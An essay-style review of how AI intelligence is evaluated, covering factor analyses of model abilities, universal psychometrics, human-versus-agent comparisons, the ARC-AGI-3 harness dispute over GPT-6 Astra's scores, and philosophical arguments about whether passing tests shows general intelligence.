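Both programmes assume that categories drawn from the study of people are useful for describing AI. A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities are correlated. For example, how many digits someone can repeat back is a fair guide to how well they reason. A simple computer program can repeat a million digits but can't reason at all, so the test measures only its digit storage.

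GPT-5's profile is similarly uneven, with full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage. In a person, that combination would suggest brain damage. The model's deficit has no such cause, so psychologists' experience of what usually accompanies memory loss in people does little to predict what else the model will get wrong.

Researchers have used factor analysis to look for the structure of abilities in AI models, treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. In 2023 Ryan Burnell, who later led DeepMind's framework, and colleagues including Hernández-Orallo analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The same year, David Ilić analysed a public leaderboard of 1,232 models and another of 88, and found a single general factor that accounted for 85%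 of the variation in scores. In 2024 Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tasks. They again found a general factor, but knowledge merged with reading and writing, though the two are separate abilities in CHC and separate domains for Hendrycks and colleagues.

A general factor in models needn't have the same explanation as g in people. If we tested children aged four to 14, nearly all their scores would be correlated because older children do better at everything. Language models differ greatly in size and training, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac, among others, for the finding that many capabilities rise closely with the computing power used in training. The general factor may therefore mostly reflect differences in that computing power. Scores from models of similar size but different design could have quite a different structure. These studies also used language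 tests, so they couldn't have detected the gap between mathematics and long-term memory.

If abilities are less connected in machines than in people, evaluators have more reason to test each one separately. A list drawn from human psychology is a sensible place to start, even if it doesn't describe how the machine works. Burnell and colleagues make only this claim for their ten faculties, and they focus on what a system can accomplish. They expect some human faculties to prove irrelevant to AI, and they expect AI to have abilities the list omits. For example, AI systems can already use LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light.

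Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to practical work. Psychologists have decades of evidence that people's test scores are related to their job performance. There is very little such evidence for AI systems, so an employer can't yet use a low planning score to predict which tasks a system will fail at. They therefore insist that anyone who deploys a system should also test it on the actual work.

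## Can one framework cover systems of very different kinds?

DeepMind's cognitive profiles and the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues both use people as the standard. This works for comparing a machine with a person, but it doesn't help much in comparing a crow with a warehouse robot. Universal psychometrics is the proposal to measure the cognitive abilities of humans, animals and machines on common scales. Its critics doubt that a test can measure the same ability in such different subjects.

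### The case for common scales

In a report that dates from 2012, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda (2022) proposed measuring the whole "machine kingdom", by which they meant any individual or collective, whether artificial, biological or hybrid. They planned to build on human psychometrics and research into animal cognition, and to add measures from information theory like those behind universal intelligence.

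*A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (2013) gives a practical reason for wanting one framework. Social networks, games and virtual worlds contain people, programs and mixtures of the two, and anyone studying them needs measures that apply to all three. Hernández-Orallo argues in his survey that dividing subjects into animals, humans and machines no longer helps evaluators. A programmer who works through an AI agent all day doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups.

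Tests made for people don't solve the problem. The psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to try their programs on IQ tests, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that such tests were not ready for that use. Hernández-Orallo argues that human psychometrics works because it is highly specialised for humans. An IQ test relies on the subject being able to read, wanting to do well and having roughly the same kind of mind as everyone else who took it.

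Universal psychometrics therefore defines a task more abstractly, as an interactive system with a rule for scoring what the subject does. The evaluator keeps the task the same and changes the interface to suit the subject. A maze could appear on a screen for a person, as a string of symbols for a program and as real corridors for a rat. The instructions can't use language, because most of the subjects don't have it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe pointed out in The Conversation that researchers who study animals already use rewards and penalties instead.

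Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, begin with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He could no longer speak and communicated slowly through equipment, so he would have done badly on a conventional intelligence test, but nobody would conclude that he lacked intelligence. A fair evaluator would change how he gave his answers and allow him more time.

The paper generalises this example. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a more universal test is the maximum of less universal ones over a variety of configurations. In symbols, if T(s, c) is the score of subject s under configuration c, then

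U(s) = max T(s, c), over all the configurations c that the test allows

A configuration might fix the test's speed, image resolution and type of reward. Suppose one subject scores 0.8 on a fast visual version and 0.3 on a slow tactile version, while a second subject scores 0.1 and 0.7. On the visual version alone, the first would seem eight times as able as the second. Their best scores are much closer, at 0.8 and 0.7.

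The evaluator can't know in advance which configuration suits an unfamiliar subject, and there are far too many to try them all. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo infer that universal tests must be adaptive, searching for a suitable configuration while the subject is being tested.

Taking the maximum also biases scores upward. If a subject's score varies by chance around 50, with a standard deviation of 5, the best of ten attempts will be about 58 on average. A subject that tries more configurations will therefore look better even if none suits it better than the others. The evaluator could avoid this by choosing the configuration in one set of trials and scoring the subject in another.

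### When a new interface makes a new test

The objection to this is that the interface affects how much a system has to do. When a language model plays an ARC-AGI-3 game from numbers instead of a picture, it has to find the shapes that a person sees at once. If the evaluator supplied a list of objects, the model would have less to do than the person. There's no obvious point between these two formats at which the model's task equals the person's.

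Rewards and time are at least as hard to standardise. A program can treat a reward of +1 the same way on every trial, but an ape that has just eaten has less reason to work for a grape, so it may do poorly only because it isn't hungry. A reinforcement learner can make 100,000 moves, while a person may lose interest after a few hundred. If both get the same number of moves, the program may have too little experience to learn anything, but if both get an hour, the program gets far more practice.

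A system's body also affects what a test measures. Opening a latched box may be a good test of problem-solving for an animal with hands, but for a dog it mostly tests how well the animal can use its muzzle.

Still, some adaptations are harmless. A history exam in braille is, for most purposes, the same exam, because it is meant to test knowledge of history, not eyesight. We can say this with some confidence because we understand what the exam is for and know a lot about how people read. With a crow or a neural network, the evaluator often doesn't know which parts of the task are incidental. The objection is therefore strongest for subjects unlike any we have tested before, which is also where universal psychometrics would be most useful.

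### People against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave the same test to 20 people and to Q-learning, the simple learning method that Legg and Veness also used.

The test consisted of seven small worlds, each with three to nine cells. The subject moved from cell to cell and collected rewards or penalties. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved in a repeating pattern that the computer generated at random. Good left rewards behind and Evil left penalties, so a subject could do well by working out which was which and staying close to Good. The score was the average reward per move, from −1 to 1, and the researchers balanced the worlds so that random moves would earn about zero.

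The program received each situation as a string of symbols. People saw coloured squares, with neutral symbols for the characters and arrows for the rewards. The researchers avoided suggestive pictures such as a lion, which would have revealed which character to avoid before people had learned anything.

People and Q-learning, a simple table-filling algorithm, got similar scores, with no statistically significant difference. The researchers took this as a reason to question the test, not as evidence that the algorithm was as intelligent as a person. Their concerns included how the test sampled environments, the role of knowledge subjects acquire along the way, the test's length, and the speed at which subjects had to work.

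In a world with three cells there is very little to learn, so a method that records what each move earned can do about as well as a much more sophisticated one. In larger worlds the number of possible situations grows quickly, and Q-learning has to learn what to do in each one separately, while a person who has understood the rule "follow Good" can apply it anywhere. People also know from experience how other creatures behave, but they have little chance to use that knowledge in a world with two mechanical characters.

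Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) built their own test because, they argued in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, every test in practical use either lacked a computational foundation or could not apply to all kinds of system, and most had both faults. Their test had a computational foundation and an interface that worked for two very different subjects, but it failed to distinguish between them.

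Everyone knew that the test had failed because they were already sure that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. This is a good way to check a test, but it means that a test meant to do without a human yardstick still needed people to calibrate it. For two unfamiliar systems, nobody would have known what result to expect.

### Tasks from animal cognition

The Animal-AI environment takes its tasks from experiments that psychologists have run on animals, instead of generating them at random. Matthew Crosby, Lucy Cheke, Hernández-Orallo and others launched it in 2019. An agent moves around a simulated arena and looks for coloured balls that represent food, among walls, ramps, tunnels and zones that end the trial.

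In one classic experiment, food is inside a transparent tube that is open at the ends. An animal that can't resist the sight of the food pushes against the side, while a more capable one walks round to an open end. Other tasks test whether the subject remembers food that has rolled out of sight, or can work out that food must be behind one screen because it isn't behind the other.

The team ran a competition that year with 900 test tasks in ten categories. Entrants could explore the arena and its objects but didn't see the tasks. The best entry solved fewer than half of them.

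*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 AI agents from the competition. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation. The children did significantly better when they had to take a detour, find food by elimination or keep track of something hidden. Both groups did badly when they had to use an object as a tool.

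This is more informative than the 2011 result because the test separated children from machines on some abilities and not on others. The pattern makes sense, since the agents had learned to move towards visible food but not to reason about food they couldn't see. The poor results on tool use are harder to interpret, because children of that age use tools every day and may have struggled with using a keyboard to push a block around.

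In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues, in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave multimodal language models control of the agent. A model received a picture of the arena and replied with a short script, such as an instruction to turn a given number of degrees and go forward a given number of steps. Then it received another picture. The models could complete some of the tasks without special training, but the children from the earlier study did better overall.

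Those models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do. The method still illustrates the problem with interfaces. A child sees the arena move and can correct a bad turn at once, whereas a model that plans a whole sequence of moves from one still picture may overshoot the food even if it knows exactly where the food is.

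Despite the environment's name, its comparisons with animals are indirect. Crows and apes did the original experiments with real food and real tubes, while the agents did simulated copies. Anyone who places a crow and a neural network on one scale has to assume that the simulated task is as hard as the original.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The same problem came up in 2026 with systems that are all of one kind. On 3 September, ARC Prize reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. The foundation had tested the same model with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that determines what a model sees, what it may remember and which tools it has.

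The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model keeps the notes it chose to write between moves, but not the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for managing long tasks. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and replaces older material with a summary when the conversation gets too long (compaction).

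The foundation ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, which is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
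| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

More reasoning effort helped a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly mattered with the adapter. With the Standard harness, it also lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer moves to finish a game. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than its best Standard result. A likely explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out much of the game again at each move, and extra effort partly makes up for this.

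OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. The score puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness.

That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which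 no leading model had got past the first.

OpenAI also estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Sol seemed far below that average with the official harness and was about ten points behind it with the two settings.

Some of the comparisons that followed were careless. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored on the semi-private ones. When Astra appeared, many outlets compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web admits that it made the same comparison, and says the fair one is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in less than two months.

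### Equal conditions or normal conditions?

The foundation kept its harness simple because, as The Decoder reported at the benchmark's launch, it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model and not that of the people who build software around it. In earlier tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't.

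A minimal harness also makes it easier to see what a model can't do by itself. A defender could add that a general system should cope with a poor memory by writing good notes. Some models do this well. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard results in December with 81.2%.

OpenAI responds that nobody uses its models this way. It trains them to keep their reasoning through a long task and deploys them with that feature on, but the official harness measured their performance without it. The same test conditions can therefore affect models differently, because discarding reasoning does little harm to a model that writes long notes and a lot to one that relies on its earlier reasoning.

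The comparison with people supports OpenAI here. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to give AI systems and humans the same procedure. But the human players remembered between moves what they had tried, what they had suspected and why. A model that retains its reasoning is closer to their situation than a model with only its notes, so the adapter is the fairer choice for comparing machines with people.

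It is a less obvious choice for comparing one company's model with another's. Each company designs its own adapter, so a higher score may reflect better software for managing memory. The reasoning that the adapter preserves is also opaque to the evaluator, whereas anyone can read a model's notes. These are the scores for three leading models in late 2026. Fable's second figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list with one score per model, and is presumably an adapter score because its Standard score is so much lower:

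| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

The choice of harness changes which model is ahead and how well the benchmark distinguishes between models. The three models are 31 points apart with the Standard harness but less than three points apart with the other, where the games have become too easy. The wider gap alone isn't a good reason to prefer the Standard harness, because it may have more to do with note-taking than with learning new games.

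Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's principle would favour the score with the adapter. If a subject's score is its best result over all permitted configurations, Astra's is 99.9%, just as Hawking's would be his result with the speech equipment. But the score then depends on which configurations the evaluator permits, since a harness that contained the solution to every game would give any model a perfect score.

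François Chollet proposed a rule for this in his reply to OpenAI, quoted by The Decoder. He rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. He admits that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but thinks it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. Since September the foundation has published both kinds of score, with labels.

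The rule is sensible, though some harnesses are hard to classify. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. Without any change to the models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%.

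Writing down a theory and testing it is a very general method, but Zeng and colleagues applied it to a benchmark whose format and 25 public games they knew, so Chollet's rule would exclude it. They also reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the total just as taking the best of ten attempts would. The Duke test suggests a way to find out how much knowledge of the games is built into a harness. If Schema's advantage held on games of an unfamiliar type, its builders would have a good case that they had added a method rather than a set of answers.

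### Testing the whole system

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind favour testing whole systems. A modern AI product has instructions from its developer and tools, and it may call on other AI systems. Companies often don't disclose how these parts fit together, and it may not be possible to separate them. Even if it is possible, a result for the model alone would not represent what people use. They add that nobody insists on testing one part of the human brain alone, though the brain also consists of interconnected systems with different functions.

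They concede that counting the harness as part of the system has a real drawback, because the intelligence we attribute to a model then depends on the software around it. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when someone hands them a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. In their example, a history test becomes a test of internet search.

The calculator comparison suits a search engine or a programming tool, but it fits retained reasoning less well, because remembering what one thought a minute ago is not much like using a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues might say that a model that needs outside software to remember its own thoughts has a memory problem. They would be right about the model, but a customer who buys the complete product, which includes that software, doesn't have that problem.

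Much of the disagreement goes away if evaluators name the system they measured. "GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness" and "GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's adapter" are different systems, and each has one score. A software company planning to build its own agent will want to know how a model performs with a minimal interface, but someone who wants an assistant for next week can ignore that figure. The Next Web objects that an assembled system scored 99.9% while OpenAI sells a model, though it also says that any developer can switch on the same features.

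But ARC Prize's adapter does not reproduce normal use either. By default the foundation gives models no extra tools, so they can't run code, and it forbids web search because a search could leak the hidden tasks. Many people who use these models for work have both code execution and web search. "As deployed" therefore covers a range of conditions, and evaluators still have to specify which they mean.

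Subtracting a fixed amount does not correct for the harness either, because the adapter added about 48 points for Gemini 4 Argon and 17 for Claude Fable 5.2. Evaluators have to test each combination of model and harness to learn how the two work together.

### Common scales with separate tests

*A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* defines universal psychometrics as the evaluation of any kind of subject "with or without universal tests". An evaluator could therefore give crows, children and language models different tests and try to place the results on one scale, much as a doctor and a steelmaker use different thermometers but can both report degrees.

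Hernández-Orallo's chapter for the OECD offers 14 abilities that could serve as scales, including navigation, planning and modelling other minds. Hernández-Orallo looks for abilities that are separable, so that a system might have one and lack another. An evaluator could then rate a self-driving car high on navigation and zero on conversation, without having to average the two.

The hard part is showing that level 3 on one test means the same as level 3 on another. Educational testers do this by having some people take both tests. Suppose a group of children average level 3 on both a spoken test and an arena test of memory for hidden objects. If a crow reaches level 2 in the arena and a language model reaches level 4 on the spoken test, we can use the children's scores to compare the crow with the model.

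This comparison only works if both tests measure the same ability in children. If children who do well in the arena often don't do well on the spoken test, the tests measure different things and the comparison is meaningless. It also assumes that the tests measure that ability in crows and models, which the children's results can't show. A model might answer the spoken questions using stories it has read about hidden objects, but be unable to keep track of a real hidden object.

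Thórisson and colleagues would make the connection through the tasks instead. This doesn't require a subject who can do both, but it does require a theory of tasks, which researchers have only sketched so far. The demand scales of Zhou and colleagues come closest to a working version, but they cover only text.

### Criteria for one class of system

A more modest option is to write a framework for one kind of system rather than for all machines. *Defining AI Agents*, by Mia Lassiter and Brinnae Bent of Duke University, does this for AI agents. They start from a basic confusion over the word "agent". People use it for a system that calls a tool, for one that pursues a goal over many steps and for one that changes its behaviour over time, although these need quite different tests.

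Lassiter and Bent describe agents on five dimensions: how they interact with their environment, how they learn and adapt, how autonomous they are, how they pursue goals, and how coherent they stay over time. For each dimension they collect existing measures. One for navigation is

SPL = (1/N) Σ S · ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

where N is the number of attempts, S is 1 if the agent reached its goal and 0 if it didn't, ℓ is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the route it took. An agent that walks 20 metres when 10 would do gets 0.5 for that attempt. If it takes the shortest route the next time and gets lost the time after, its score over the three is 0.5. Like ARC-AGI-3, this measure rewards efficiency, but it compares the agent with the best possible route and needs no human players.

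Another measure scores how well an agent uses its tools. The agent earns 1 point for the best use of a tool, loses 1 for misuse and loses half a point for ignoring a better tool. If it has ten opportunities and makes the best use of a tool in six, misuses one in two and ignores a better one in two, it gets 3 points out of 10, or 0.3.

Neither formula would make sense for a crow or a program that labels photographs, because both assume a lot about the subject. Those assumptions are part of the formulas' appeal, since they let evaluators measure something definite. But the results can't show how an agent compares with anything outside its class, and they may not even transfer within it. Lassiter and Bent report the view that spatial skill depends heavily on scale, and that an agent trained to stitch wounds, where centimetres matter, will therefore fail at planning a city.

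The harness problem also remains. Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which addresses it by running agents on nine existing benchmarks through one shared harness and checking for shortcuts. This makes the results easier to compare, but it is open to the objection that OpenAI made to ARC Prize. Coherence over time, one of the five dimensions, includes keeping a consistent memory and intention through a task. GPT-6 Astra would probably do much better on this dimension with its reasoning preserved than with only its notes, so even a framework for agents alone has to define which software counts as part of the agent.

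## Can passing tests show that a system is generally intelligent?

Even if a system passed every test and evaluators agreed on exactly what they were testing, including its software, some philosophers and AI researchers would deny that this showed general intelligence. They argue that good behaviour isn't enough to establish whether intelligence produced it, or that no limited set of tests can show that an ability is general. Four academics disagreed in *Nature* in February 2026, arguing that language models had already done enough to count as AGI.

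### Block's look-up machine

The result of a Turing test depends partly on the judge. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), points out that a judge may reject an intelligent machine because it sounds like a machine, or accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private.

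Block therefore considers a stricter standard that doesn't need a judge: a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then describes a machine that meets this standard:

1. Its programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite.
2. They keep the conversations in which one side's replies are all sensible. To make the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
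3. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and gives the next sentence.
4. After each further remark, it searches for conversations that match everything so far and does the same again.

Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant only because he copies each one's moves against the other.

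The argument depends on the judgement that the machine isn't intelligent even though it would respond sensibly to anything. If that is right, whether a system is intelligent depends on how it works inside as well as on what it does. But Block doesn't require an intelligent system to work like a human brain. He would accept that Martians with very different thought processes could be intelligent, and claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up every reply, rule intelligence out.

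Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. His rough figures allow for 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10^1,500 possible hour-long conversations. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block replies that he is criticising a definition of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. If being intelligent simply meant being able to respond sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that ability would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor.

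This reply is a good defence of a claim about definitions, but it doesn't show that passing a test is poor evidence of intelligence in machines people can actually build. Similarly, a perfect forgery of a banknote is logically possible, so looking right isn't what makes a banknote genuine, but checking the watermark is still a sensible way to find out whether it is.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested another way to save the definition, which was to require the system to respond sensibly without its search growing explosively as the conversation got longer. Block answered that this concedes his point, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct reply to Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Because Block stipulates that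 every reply is sensible, this argument has to show that intelligent conversation involves more than sensible replies.

### Roitblat on benchmarks

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat (2025) applies Block's argument to modern benchmarks. He points out that evaluators commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent if they conclude that a system is generally intelligent because it passed a test that a generally intelligent system would pass. In his example, we can't tell who took the cookies just from seeing that the jar is empty.

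A puzzle he discusses shows how different methods can give the same answer. Someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. One solver tries every arrangement and finds that none works. Another notices that each domino covers one square of each colour, while the two missing corners were the same colour. Both correctly answer "no", but only the second has an idea that works for a board of any size.

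He also describes how a system could pass ARC without doing any reasoning. A computer would generate all the grid patterns that fit the benchmark's constraints, people would label each pattern with the rules it could illustrate, and the model would output those labels. The literal version is about as impractical as Block's machine, since there are 10^900 ways to fill a 30-by-30 grid with ten colours. A looser version is realistic, because developers can train models on huge numbers of artificial puzzles, as some ARC contestants did.

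The important premise is that some other method could realistically have produced the result. Pointing out the fallacy proves little by itself, since scientists constantly reason from effects to their most likely causes. A pass is stronger evidence of an ability when systems without that ability rarely pass.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has some general ability, and systems with that ability pass a certain test 90% of the time. If the answers are public and systems without the ability pass just as often, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. If only 10% of systems without the ability pass, a pass raises the chance to 50%, and passing a second, independent test with the same pass rates raises it to 90%. The second pass raises the chance much less if the same shortcut works on both tests.

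Roitblat also argues that no set of benchmarks can establish generality, because each benchmark contains specific problems with known answers, whereas general intelligence includes the ability to innovate in ways nobody anticipated. This argument depends on defining "general" to include unanticipated problems. Evaluators can draw conclusions about office tasks from a random sample of 1,000 of them, but they cannot randomly sample problems that nobody has thought of.

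Roitblat is right that testing can't provide this kind of proof, though it can't for people either. His point about known answers is weaker, because mathematicians or a computer can check a proposed proof of an open problem without an answer key. He wrote in 2025 that the models of the time couldn't solve problems requiring insight unless somebody had already published the answer. AI systems have since solved several famous open problems, which is strong evidence against such a limit on AI in general.

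Roitblat also questions how much credit a system deserves for passing a test. People choose the problem, the training data, the form of the input and the measure of success, and the model then adjusts its parameters. Roitblat compares this to driving most of a marathon and walking across the finish line. He notes that in one study comparing a language model with doctors, the researchers had spent a long time refining the model's prompt. This is a good reason to report how much help a system received. Roitblat wants carefully designed experiments on whether a competence is general, so he doesn't reject behavioural evidence altogether.

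### The argument that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks think we should judge machines by the same standard we use for other people. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that we rely on conversation, behaviour and problem-solving to judge whether people understand, without looking inside their heads, and that no single test is decisive.

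Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the article, describes three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, a higher rate than for the actual humans. The second includes a gold-medal performance at an academic olympiad, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his co-authors think leading language models have reached the first two levels, and that the third can't be necessary for general intelligence because few people reach it.

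They reject several other requirements:

- **A body.** We would regard an alien who communicated only by radio as intelligent.
- **Autonomy.** An oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never started a conversation.
- **Freedom from error.** People have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently.
- **Efficient learning.** A chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a single year.

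Their case depends on the principle that evidence good enough for a person is good enough for a machine. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to this in a comment on Daily Nous. He argues that a quick look in a shop is usually enough to tell that an apple is real, but if you learn that people have been making convincing fakes, you should look more closely, and doing so isn't prejudice.

Maudlin's objection is strong because people's abilities tend to go together, so we can use a person's exam results to infer abilities that the exam didn't test. We can't assume the same of a language model, so we need more evidence to call it intelligent, but this doesn't show that it lacks intelligence. Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system of practical size can produce mostly good answers, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

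### The published replies

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in *Nature* on 9 April 2026, Alfredo Vannacci argues that the comparison between people and models is misleading. We don't fully understand how the human mind works, so we explain people's behaviour by calling them intelligent. He argues that we already have an explanation for language models' behaviour, because developers trained them to predict the next token. In an Italian essay, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he adds that a model's complexity doesn't make it mysterious, because we know its design and what its training optimised.

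But knowing how a model was trained doesn't tell us what it learned. Memorising an answer and learning a general method of solving equations might both help it predict text. Vannacci would accept AGI only if a system's known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. No machine that follows the laws of physics could meet that condition if we understood its mechanism well enough. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent.

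*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus (from the Austin workshop), makes more use of evidence. The three accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing increasingly good statistical approximations of intelligence with intelligence itself. They had published a shorter version of the reply in *Nature*, and the same argument appears in a preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*.

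In the 1960s, psychology researchers trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without. The pigeons could also sort photographs they hadn't seen before, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent study, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld a firm judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

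The news study is good evidence that matching answers can hide different ways of judging. But the researchers found the difference by observing more behaviour, including expressions of confidence. The study therefore shows that a test recording only the final answer is too crude, and leaves open what a better test could establish.

Calling a model a "statistical approximation" doesn't show much about whether it is generally intelligent. Critics often mean that models can interpolate between examples they have seen but can't extrapolate beyond them. Commenters on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, disagreed about this. One pointed out that the distinction is very hard to apply to inputs with a huge number of dimensions, where almost anything new counts as extrapolation. It is also hard to apply because nobody can precisely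 describe the range of a language model's training text.

Some of the other evidence in the reply is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that gain depends on costs, laws and how companies organise work, as well as on what AI can do. They also dismiss AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because the solutions mostly recombined known techniques and some of the problems were simply obscure. AI systems have since solved much more famous problems, to which the point about obscurity doesn't apply.

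Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their causal roles. But a functionalist can agree with Block about the look-up machine, because its internal states don't interact as beliefs and desires do. The argument from conversation and problem-solving is closer to the behaviourism that Block was attacking. Chen and colleagues are not known to have published a response to any of these replies.

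### What better tests can rule out

Keeping test questions private prevents a system from memorising the answers but, as with ARC, it can still practise on similar questions. The newsletter issue *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) summarises a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, half of which were saturated. The study found that keeping questions private had no robust protective effect against saturation. This suggests that even private tests may not stay useful for long, but it doesn't prove cheating, because saturation can also mean that models have improved.

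Tasks that evaluators write after a model's training are harder to prepare for, especially if they depend on new information. In CL-Bench, for example, the model must reason from new information supplied in the prompt. According to the same newsletter, GPT-5.1, now an old model, solved only 23.7% of the tasks. A high score on such a test would be hard to explain by memory alone.

Block's ideal machine would pass even these tests, if they fitted within its time limit, because it stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could type. But no machine that memorises whole conversations could pass them in practice. Even if it could store one conversation on every atom in the observable universe, it would hold only about one in 10^1,420 of the conversations in Block's estimate. It would almost certainly have no stored reply for a new task drawn from a sufficiently wide range.

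A more realistic worry is that a system could pass by combining memory with tricks, which Block thought might be enough to match most people in a Turing test. Varying the format helps to expose such shortcuts. Roitblat suggests that a model might work out who "they" are in a sentence about councilmen and demonstrators because it associates councilmen with fear. An evaluator could write sentences in which that association leads to the wrong answer. On the chessboard puzzle, a much larger board would make trying every arrangement impractical but would not lengthen the argument about colours.

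Another useful check is to remove essential information. If a model still gives the right diagnosis without the scan it supposedly relied on, it must be getting the answer some other way. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical research in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after minor changes.

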